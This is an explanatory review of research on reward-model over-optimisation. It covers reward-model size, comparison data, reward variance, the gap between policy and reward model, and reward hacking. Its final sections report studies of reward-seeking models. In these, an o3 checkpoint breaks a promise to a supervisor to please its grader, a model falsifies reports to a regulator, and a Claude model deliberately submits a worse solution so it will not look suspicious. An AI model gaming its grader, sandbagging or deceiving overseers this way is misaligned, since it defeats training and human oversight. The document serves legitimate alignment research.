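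These results partly support the sceptical view. Reward models of the same size can differ widely in robustness, so something besides size must matter, but accuracy on ordinary comparisons explains only part of the difference. The story-writing experiments support this too, since the judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate than the answer-only judges but still trained worse policies. However, Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong verifiers made a similar mix of mistakes at very different rates, as one would expect if robustness depended mainly on how often a judge is wrong.

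### What parameters and comparisons each buy

Bai and colleagues asked whether a developer should invest in a larger dataset or a larger reward model. On their helpfulness comparisons, accuracy roughly followed

accuracy = 0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10^11) + 0.015·log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. A reward model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons would therefore be right 72% of the time. Bai and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere in the paper they give log(64) as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. Ten times the parameters then adds 0.007 × 2.3, or about 1.6 percentage points, and ten times the comparisons adds about 3.5.

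Whatever the base of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons has about the same effect as 140 times as many parameters. Going from Anthropic's smallest reward model to its largest, a 4,000-fold increase in parameters, adds 5.8 points, as would about 48 times as many comparisons.

Planning a budget around these figures would be unwise. When Bai and colleagues trained on a public dataset of comparisons between summaries, accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula they tried described the change. They wondered whether this was because a 6B model had generated the data. The formula behind these figures also adds the two effects separately, which assumes that an extra comparison improves a small reward model as much as a large one.

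Experiments by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI cast doubt on that assumption. The team kept the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons used to train it, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. More data gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, although the coefficients a and b changed less regularly than they had with size. When the team varied size and data together, larger reward models generally improved faster as the data grew. A developer with plenty of comparisons therefore has more reason to want a large reward model.

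With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. The team tried two ways of quadrupling the training to find out whether the models needed more training or more information.

| Training data | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.686 |
| The same 2,000, seen four times | 0.684 |
| 8,000 different comparisons, seen once | 0.655 |

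Repeating the same comparisons did not raise the gold reward, while adding new ones raised it substantially. Larger reward models did not get past the 2,000-comparison threshold much sooner than small ones. This counts slightly against the idea that larger models start with more useful knowledge, since such knowledge would probably reduce the number of examples they need. However, Gao and colleagues warn that other internal findings contradicted this result and that it may be an artefact of their set-up.

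Better training data can help a small reward model outscore a much larger one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of open reward models trained on 26 million curated comparisons. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 68.8 on one pair of tests, while an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters averaged 61.5. The newer model also started from a more recent language model, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

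Size still helped when the data stayed the same. The versions based on Qwen3 scored 68.8, 72.1, 74.9 and 76.2 as they grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. But an 8B version based on Llama 3.1 scored 82.5, so changing the starting model at a fixed size added 6.3 points, almost as much as the 7.4 points gained by making the Qwen3 version thirteen times larger. The scores of NVIDIA's two 14B reward models were similarly sensitive to the starting model, and one of the two did worse than guessing in its thinking mode.

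### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

The strongest theoretical support for the importance of data comes from *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, in which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a limit on how much any policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. The limit does not depend on the size of the reward model.

Their theory assumes a fixed set of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and the pairs are selected without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The policy uses these comparisons to choose a suitable answer. Its gain is the expected gold reward of that answer minus μ, the expected gold reward of a starting policy that has no information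 about the rewards.

The KL distance K limits the gain, by the following argument.

1. For any quantity f, the average of f under the trained policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy. This is a standard inequality in information theory.
2. Let f be t times the chosen answer's reward above μ, where t is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so its rewards follow the normal distribution, and the logarithm in step 1 is at most t²σ²/2.
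3. Therefore t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

This is the same square-root relationship with KL distance that Bai and colleagues had seen in their training runs.

The number of comparisons separately limits how much the policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward answer among those 2pM.

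To bound the expected gain Z from that best answer, note that e^(tZ) can be no larger than 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over all those answers, where R is an answer's reward. The average of that total is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives the inequality in step 3 again, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Together the two limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further cannot raise the ceiling. With p = 0.01, the figures are as follows.

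| Comparisons | Useful KL distance, at most (nats) | Gain, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ |

Each tenfold increase in data allows another 2.3 nats of useful optimisation, but going from 100,000 to a million comparisons raises the maximum gain by only 14%. On this account, data is better than size only in that it sets the limit, and improvement still takes much more data.

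Stopping at 7.6 nats is not necessarily safe. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset and policy that come within a factor of √2 of the ceiling, but only when the KL budget and the dataset are both very large. The construction uses M comparisons to rank about √(2M) answers, and the gain it guarantees depends on log(p√(2M)). At 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, that logarithm is only 1.5 nats.

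The bound also concerns the height of the peak and does not explain the decline that follows. Beyond the limit the bound stays flat, whereas real gold rewards often fall. The proxy in the theory can be the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the data, and optimising such an estimate never lowers the gold reward on average. Real reward models fall short of that ideal. In OpenAI's results, the coefficient that improved most clearly with size was b, which describes how the gains slow and reverse.

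### Testing the ceiling at three sizes

Aouad and colleagues then checked whether real reward models follow the predicted pattern. A 70B reward model from NVIDIA supplied the gold rewards. They trained the proxies from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4B model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chat dataset, and they paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased the training set from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts.

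For the test, the same 4B model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers applied best-of-n up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy. They then fitted the peaks with a + b·√(log M), where a and b are unrelated to the coefficients in OpenAI's laws.

| Proxy | Variation in the peaks that the formula explains |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | 99.2% |
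| 1.7B | 98.9% |
| 4B | 97.2% |

Formulas in which the peak grows with M or √M fitted much worse. For the 0.6B proxy, a formula using log M fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation, so the exact shape can't be determined from those runs. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted the answers to imitate KL-penalised reinforcement learning. When they used noisy labels with the two smaller proxies, changing about a third of the 300,000 choices, the formula still explained about 95% or more of the variation.

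The pattern therefore holds at all three sizes, but the sizes may not be equivalent. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each proxy, so a larger proxy could have a higher peak at every value of M and still fit just as well. They left training a policy and using human labels to future work.

The most serious reply is that the theory assumes rewards are independent, so learning that one answer is good reveals nothing about any other answer. A real reward model is useful because it can generalise. If people prefer the correct solution to one equation, it may learn to favour correct solutions to other equations, provided it can recognise them. A larger pretrained model might recognise more of them, but the independence assumption excludes this advantage.

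The experiments depended on generalisation, because the test prompts and their answers were new to the proxies. In the theory, p has to represent this ability, and Aouad and colleagues describe it as a stylised measure of how well preference data carries over between prompts. If a larger reward model generalises better, a larger p could represent it. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 lifts the ceiling exactly as much as collecting ten times the comparisons. The formula's lack of a size term is therefore weak evidence that size does not matter.

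### When a smaller reward model does better

The simplest evidence that size does not protect reward models would be a large model that falls for tricks a small one resists. *HARVE* tests for this with 1,203 pairs of answers. For about two-thirds of the pairs, two New York lawyers drafted or revised questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, such as an invented authority, a gap in the reasoning or a missing caveat that the answer needed. The flawed answers were on average only 1% longer, so a preference for length could not explain the results. The remaining pairs came from an existing benchmark and included answers that were well written but off topic.

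The table shows how often each reward model scored the good answer higher on the 967 test pairs.

| Reward model | Parameters | Good answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 67.5% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% |
| GRM (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 74.2% |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 8B | 71.8% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 84.1% |
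| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% |

The largest reward model came third, behind a 3B and an 8B model from Skywork. *HARVE* says it did worse than several smaller models on most of the 13 categories, but the paper's figures show it doing better than that. It beat each of the two Skywork models in six categories, lost in five and tied in two. Much of its overall deficit came from off-topic answers, where it chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 81% for the 3B model and 92% for the 8B one. It was the best of all the models at spotting missing caveats.

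The ranking is weak evidence on whether size protects against over-optimisation, because it mixes model families and training data and involves no optimisation pressure. Within the InternLM2 family, the 20B model scored ten points higher than the 1.8B one. The benchmark does show, however, that parameter count is a poor guide for choosing among available reward models.

Anthropic's largest reward model, at 52B parameters, also made confident mistakes. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and report 86% accuracy, against an average human score of 75%. But on three of the comparisons, the 52B model confidently scored a thorough, sophisticated but misleading reply above one that admitted ignorance.

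The worst case was a misleading account of American presidential elections that the Anthropic researchers wrote themselves. They began by claiming to have looked up the answer on a government website, then gave the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250. The real figures are 538 and 270. Bai and colleagues had trained the reward model only on replies written by language models, and they think this may be why it misjudged the account so badly. They conclude that their reward models are not robust to deliberate attack.

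In this example, 52 billion parameters were not enough to make up for a gap in the training data. This is not evidence that a smaller reward model would have done better, and a small one might be even less likely to detect the false figures.

### Accurate reward models that teach badly

A reward model can also rank answers correctly and still be of little use in training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, traced this to low reward variance, which means that the model's scores differ little across the answers a policy is likely to write. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the size of the differences between them determines how strongly each reinforcement learning update favours one answer over another.

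Suppose a policy writes two answers to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them 0.4 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the better answer higher, but the variance of the rewards is 0.01 for the first model and 0.000025 for the second. Razin and colleagues proved that the minimum time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance. The second model's variance is 400 times smaller, so its minimum time is about seven times as long.

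Razin and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while an almost completely inaccurate one can improve it quickly. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a very high score and ranks nearly everything else wrongly, so the policy quickly learns to produce that answer. This is an extreme case, and they stress that accurate reward models are not inherently bad for training.

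Their experiments used a 2.8B Pythia policy, with an existing reward model as the source of gold rewards. They trained five reward models from that policy, varying the share of prompts for which the training comparisons used the policy's own answers rather than answers from a public dataset. They also compressed the differences between the gold reward's scores without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale, and the table includes three of the five trained models.

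| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

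The compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one learned reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself did. After one pass, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The exact correlations mean little because there were only a few reward models, and the researchers had designed one of them to make the point.

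The finding about training data is more relevant to over-optimisation. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset's answers but poor on the policy's own answers tended to cause reward hacking. All five trained models started from the same network, so size cannot explain the difference. This is some of the most direct evidence that training on the right comparisons protects against over-optimisation. A standard benchmark would have ranked the reward models in nearly the opposite order.

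Low variance in a reward model's scores is a different weakness from being easy to exploit. A reward model that barely separates the policy's answers mainly slows training, and it may even look robust after a given number of training steps because the policy has hardly moved. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner for policies trained on learned reward models than for those trained on the gold reward itself, and sometimes fell. Variance matters less for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

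None of these experiments tested whether larger reward models produce more variance. Anthropic's larger test models spread the average scores of different policies further apart, which is weak evidence that they do. But telling policies apart by their average scores is a different task from telling apart the answers of a single policy.

Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on several policies. The 8B model scored 74.5 on RewardBench, below a 2B model at 88.4 and a 3B model at 90.9. Another 2B model gave the highest reward variance for every policy and the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise with it. The best model for raising the gold reward differed between policies, because a reward model that clearly separates one policy's answers may give another's almost identical scores.

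## The case that protection depends on the gap between policy and reward model

Razin and colleagues found that the reward model that improved one policy most was not the best for another. Robustness may likewise depend on the policy as well as the reward model. On this view, a reward model's robustness depends on how much more capable the policy is than the reward model, so a reward model of any fixed size will fail once policies improve enough.

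1. Every measurement of robustness comes from optimising particular policies against a reward model. A peak at 20 nats describes how the reward model held up against those policies.
2. Every reward model overrates some answers, and over-optimisation sets in when the policy produces enough of them.
3. A more capable policy can write answers that a weaker one cannot, and the reward model will overrate some of these. A weak policy can pad an answer or agree with the user, but it takes a stronger one to invent a convincing court case or hide a false step in a long proof.
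4. A reward model that held up against one policy may therefore fail against a stronger one, even though the reward model itself has not changed.

Step 3 is the doubtful one because it shows only what a stronger policy could write, not what training would lead it to write. A more capable policy also gives good answers more easily, and those score highly too.

Suppose a reward model gives credit to any solution that looks correct. A weak policy solves 30% of the problems and writes a convincing wrong solution to 10% of the rest, so 7% of its answers earn undeserved credit. A stronger policy solves 80% and writes a convincing wrong solution to 60% of the rest, so 12% of its answers earn undeserved credit. That is more than the weak policy, but a smaller share of all the credit it earns (13% instead of 19%). If the stronger policy solved only 10% of a harder set of problems and still wrote convincing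 wrong solutions to 60% of the rest, 54% of its answers would earn undeserved credit, which would be 84% of its total. The danger from a more capable policy therefore depends on the task, and on whether its ability to solve problems keeps up with its ability to write convincing answers.

### Deliberate manipulation

A policy can exploit a reward model without any knowledge of it. If padded answers happen to score well, training makes padding more common. Adversarial Goodhart, the remaining category in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, covers policies that manipulate the proxy. Such a policy has some idea of what the reward model scores highly and tailors its answers accordingly.

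Ordinary training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has produced it by chance. If an answer that the reward model overrates turns up once in ten million attempts, a run of a million answers has only about a 10% chance of including it. A policy that could work out the reward model's weakness might write that answer at the first attempt, so errors too rare to matter in today's experiments could become important.

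This is why Gao and colleagues advised caution in extrapolating their fitted laws to more capable policies. They also raised the possibility of "phase changes that break the trends seen in this paper". Researchers could not predict such a change from a smooth improvement in robustness with reward model size.

Abrupt changes already had some precedent. Gao and colleagues cite *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents with flawed rewards in a range of reinforcement learning environments. In some environments, the agents' behaviour shifted suddenly as they became more capable. The agents were not language models trained against learned reward models, so the result makes a sudden failure more plausible here but doesn't show how likely it is.

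### Gaining less, peaking earlier and falling further

Studies that vary policy size report several outcomes that are easy to confuse. A larger policy may gain less from training, or its gold reward may peak earlier or fall further after the peak. OpenAI's fitted law for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·log d), helps separate them. The gold reward peaks at d* = exp(a/b − 1), which depends only on the ratio of a to b. Halving both a and b halves the gain but leaves the peak at the same d, while raising b alone makes the peak earlier and the fall steeper. The values below are illustrative.

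| Policy | a | b | KL distance at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak | Loss between the peak and 50 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.0 | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 0.25 |
| Gains less | 0.5 | 0.20 | 20.1 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Peaks earlier and falls further | 1.0 | 0.45 | 11.5 | 1.53 | 0.68 |

A smaller gain is poor evidence for the gap view, because a policy that already answers 90% of questions correctly can improve by at most 10 points, however good the reward model is. An earlier peak or a deeper fall is much closer to what the gap view predicts.

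The gap view also implies a rough numerical prediction. In an earlier example, each tenfold increase in reward model size lowered b by 0.05. If only the ratio of policy size to reward model size mattered, a tenfold increase in policy size would raise b by the same 0.05, and a fivefold increase would raise it by about 0.035. With a = 1 and b starting at 0.40, the fivefold increase would move the peak from 20 to about 13 nats.

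### Larger policies that peaked no earlier

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, most visibly under best-of-n. But the KL distance at which gold reward peaked and the gap between proxy and gold reward were almost the same for both policies. A 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

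This surprised them because they had thought the larger policy might over-optimise substantially faster, as policies do against smaller reward models. In the first comparison, increasing the ratio of policy size to reward model size from 100 to 500 hardly changed the peak. So the simple version of the gap view, in which only the ratio of sizes matters, looks wrong for these policies.

Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on theoretical work that treats this kind of training as Bayesian inference. The starting policy gives each answer its prior probability, and training raises or lowers these probabilities according to the reward. A larger policy starts from a better set of answers, but on this account it does not optimise against the reward model any more strongly at a given KL distance.

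For best-of-n, that is true almost by definition, because the usual formula gives the same distance for a given n whichever policy wrote the answers. Best-of-n can also only show whether a more capable policy already writes more answers that the reward model overrates. It cannot show whether that policy would learn to exploit the reward model sooner, because the policy does not learn from the scores. The reinforcement learning runs are the better test, and they gave the same result.

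In the more recent rubric experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run with the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, using policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as well as the original 7 billion. All three were Qwen2.5 models trained with the same prompts and settings. For all three, the exploitation rate, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects, began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

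The larger policies reached a higher reward from the panel, although GPT-4o-mini's reward ended at similar levels for all three. The panel's reward peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B and step 400 for the 32B. Step 400 was the end of the 32B run, so that policy may not have finished improving. At every size, choosing the checkpoint that GPT-4o-mini scored highest, which came late in the run, would have lost only 0.45% to 1.81% of the panel's reward compared with the checkpoint the panel scored highest.

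The similar exploitation rates count against the idea that larger policies find more of a verifier's errors. They are weaker evidence about a policy much more capable than its verifier, because even the 32B policy may not have been better at medicine than GPT-4o-mini. Much of the exploitation, such as naming a drug without its dose, also took so little skill that a 7B policy can do it as well as a 32B one.

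### Larger policies that peaked earlier

The best evidence for the gap view comes from the story-writing runs, in which Raychev and colleagues trained policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters against judges with 4 billion. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, the gold ratings of the two smallest policies peaked around step 460, near the end of training. The 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130, although the 8B policy's peak was the highest of the four.

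Under answer-only judges of the same size, larger policies did better. The 4B policy's gold rating peaked at 1488 at step 420 and the 8B policy's at 1736 at step 450, so a larger policy did not peak earlier under every judge.

The effect of the kind of judge also depended on the policy. The table shows how much higher the peak gold rating was with the 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge than with the thinking judge of the same size.

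| Policy | Lead of the answer-only judge (Elo points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The smallest policy did about equally well with either judge. The largest scored about 300 points higher when trained with the answer-only judge than with the thinking judge, enough to win 85% of comparisons. This could be because the thinking judge had weaknesses that only a capable policy could exploit, or because larger policies learn more from any judge, so that every difference between judges grows with policy size. The intervals are wide, and they cover uncertainty in the matches between stories but not variation between training runs.

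The better way to divide 12B parameters between the policy and the judge depended on the kind of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8B policy and a 4B judge averaged 1645 over the run's five best ratings, compared with 1513 for a 4B policy and an 8B judge. With thinking judges, the 4B policy and 8B judge did better, by 1488 to 1402. Raychev and colleagues warn that the total number of parameters does not measure how much compute is used, especially when one of the judges writes out its reasoning.

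They suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but say the runs do not identify the cause. Each setting was run only once and the ratings are noisy, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain. The 190-step gap between the 4B and 8B peaks is probably too large for noise in the ratings alone to explain, but a second run of each could still give a different result.

### Larger policies that gained less or hacked less

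In the GLM experiments, Hou and colleagues measured how much policies of different sizes improved on mathematics, programming and science questions. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. They call this inverse scaling and suspect that inaccurate reward models are part of the cause.

Gains also shrank with policy size under a 200B reward model, and none of the policies was larger than that, so the result does not show that large policies overwhelm small reward models. A simpler explanation is that the larger policies could already answer more of the questions. Hou and colleagues report only how much each policy gained, not whether its performance peaked earlier or fell afterwards, so their comparison does not test the gap view directly.

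Results differ again for policies that take images as well as text. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to decide whether to answer or refuse harmless and risky questions about images. One reward scored only the answer's structure and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. Both were fixed rules with no learned parameters.

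A much larger model from the same family, with 235 billion parameters, served as the gold judge. It identified answers that got their reward by hacking and compared each policy's answers before and after reinforcement learning on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Answers judged to be reward hacking, structure-only reward | Average change in quality, reward with keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | +0.21 |
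| 4B | 33.2% | +0.48 |
| 8B | 19.1% | +0.01 |
| 32B | 18.3% | +0.22 |

Larger policies hacked the structure-only reward less, but improved little beyond 8B. Even at 32B, the gold judge rated 54.9% of answers worse than the policy's answers before reinforcement learning. With the keyword reward, that share fell to 26.4%, and average quality rose slightly at every size. Improving the reward therefore helped the 32B policy more than scaling from 8B to 32B had.

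The 32B policy did not hack the most, although the simplest version of the gap view implies that it should have. The rule was the same for every policy, so the gap was widest for the largest one. But it takes no ability to discover that refusing earns reward, and a 2B policy can refuse as well as a 32B one. The experiment shows that larger policies are less prone to crude exploits, perhaps because they start from better answers. It does not show what happens when the rule has errors that only a strong policy could find.

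The effect of policy size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. Under DAPO, a relative of GRPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B. Under RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group, the rate stayed between 67% and 68%, while the share of harmless questions on which training made the answer worse rose from 79.5% to 86.1%. Under GRPO, the hacking rate was between 48% and 53% at every size.

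### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured optimisation. Gao and colleagues compared policies by KL distance, while Raychev and colleagues reported their peaks by training step. In OpenAI's runs without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the story-writing policies had followed the same rule at the same rate, a peak at step 320 would be at about six times the KL distance of one at step 130. But if the square root of KL distance grew about two and a half times as fast for the 8B policy, both peaks would be at the same KL distance.

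The 8B policy may well have moved faster, although in OpenAI's runs the 6B policy covered less KL distance than the 1.2B one in the same number of steps. The two teams used different optimisation algorithms, so OpenAI's result may not apply to the story-writing runs, and the KL records from those runs are too heavily processed to show whether the 8B policy moved faster.

These studies also tested few policy sizes. The OpenAI comparison used two, so a failure that begins at some threshold of ability would go unnoticed if both policies were on the same side of it. The rubric study used three and the story-writing study four, but only the two largest policies in the story-writing study peaked clearly before the end. A sudden change like the one Pan and colleagues reported would be hard to recognise in so few points.

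Parameter count is also a crude measure of a policy's ability. OpenAI's 6B policy came from the GPT-3 family, and Qwen3's 8B model would outperform it on almost any task despite being only slightly larger. Training can also change a policy's ability without changing its size. If protection depends on ability rather than size, an 8B policy from 2025 might expose weaknesses that a 6B policy from 2022 could not. The OpenAI and story-writing results could then both be right, because they would describe policies of different ability.

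The task also matters, because a larger policy should have an advantage only where exploiting the reward model takes skill. Any policy can exploit a rubric verifier that overlooks a missing dose or a rule that rewards refusals. Judging a short story leaves more room for subtly catering to the judge's preferences.

### Two good answers are harder to compare

A reward model could also fail against stronger policies even if they don't manipulate it. Bai and colleagues had too few comparisons between two good replies, and their reward models were less accurate on those pairs. A stronger policy writes good replies more often, so more of the comparisons that decide its training are the kind the reward model judges worst.

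Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because even a perfect reward model could not predict individual choices between two almost equal answers much better than chance. This loss alone would not cause over-optimisation.

The same bias in a reward model causes more wrong rankings as the policy's answers become more alike in quality. Suppose a reward model adds half a point to the longer of two answers. The bias cannot change the ranking if the better answer leads by 2 points, but if that answer leads by only 0.2 points and is shorter, the reward model will rank the worse one higher. Training on such rankings would favour length over substance.

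A larger reward model might have less of this bias, but Bai and colleagues lacked comparisons between good answers. If that lack is the main cause, new comparisons between the current policy's answers should help more directly than extra parameters. The gap between policy and reward model would then be partly a difference between the answers the policy now writes and those the reward model was trained on.

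### Whether policies reason about their graders

Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that has beliefs about what the reward model favours and acts on them. This was speculation when the OpenAI experiments appeared in 2022, but by 2026 there was evidence that some frontier models did this during training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a study of reward-seeking by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A grader can be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor.

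Ordinary behaviour is not enough to detect this, because a model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The team therefore changed the model's beliefs so that the two conflicted. They generated documents such as news articles, training manuals and academic papers, written as if the grader rewarded one style of programming and users preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the two styles swapped.

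The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f and users do not − rate of style f when users prefer f and the grader does not

If the first copy uses f in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. The reversal is needed because a model told only that the grader likes a certain style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The main comparison expresses each rate as log-odds, so a change from 90% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 59%.

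The styles were neutral choices in Python, such as single or double quotation marks. Each set of beliefs used about 4,600 documents per side. The team compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European regulation. To validate the method, they trained three models to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the largest gaps favoured the correct authority each time.

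The team then applied the method to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

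The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint usually broke the promise even before the documents were introduced. The belief that changed its behaviour was that the grader rewards honesty. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break the promise less often, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. In their summary for OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that the effect appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad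 consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always skips difficult tests, which is reward hacking but doesn't require the model to think about the grader. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly well while the grader is accurate. The two seem to be related, though. Training GPT-OSS-120B to reward hack raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points.

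Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on its own models, which suggest that o3 is not a special case. A monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was contributing to the score. Another Claude model gained access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

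Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. OpenAI's run may have involved more reinforcement learning, or Olmo 3 may contain less information about how developers train and grade models. The replication was a course project and does not invalidate the o3 measurements, but it makes it less likely that reinforcement learning has this effect in general.

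This evidence makes adversarial Goodhart a more realistic concern than it was in 2022, at least for frontier models, but it does not yet show that a reward-seeking policy would defeat a learned reward model. The documents in the o3 experiment described an automatic grader of programs, and the styles it supposedly preferred were not errors that a policy had to discover. None of these studies varied the size of the reward model. A larger one might leave a reward-seeking policy fewer errors to exploit. Size would then still help, but the curves measured on weaker policies might no longer predict by how much.

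### An experiment that could decide the question

Separating the effect of reward model size from that of the gap would require varying both models in a grid and including pairs in which the policy is far more capable than the reward model. Existing studies each do part of this. Anthropic's 2022 runs used 13 of the 49 possible pairs of seven policies and seven reward models, but never a policy larger than its reward model. Raychev and colleagues ran 8 of 20 possible pairs for each kind of judge. The GLM study used several policies, two reward models and questions with checkable answers, but measured only the final gains.

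With a complete grid, the two views give clearly different predictions. The next table shows the KL distance at the peak, in nats, under the same illustrative law as before, with a = 1 and b changing by 0.05 for each tenfold difference.

| Policy's size | Small reward model, if only its size matters | Small reward model, if only the gap matters | Reward model ten times larger, if only its size matters | Reward model ten times larger, if only the gap matters |
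|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the small reward model | 20 | 20 | 41 | 41 |
| 10 times larger | 20 | 11.5 | 41 | 20 |
| 100 times larger | 20 | 7.4 | 41 | 11.5 |

Making both models ten times larger gives a developer no extra protection if only the gap matters, but moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats if only the reward model's size matters. The actual effect could lie between these, or the peak could stay put for several policy sizes and then move abruptly.

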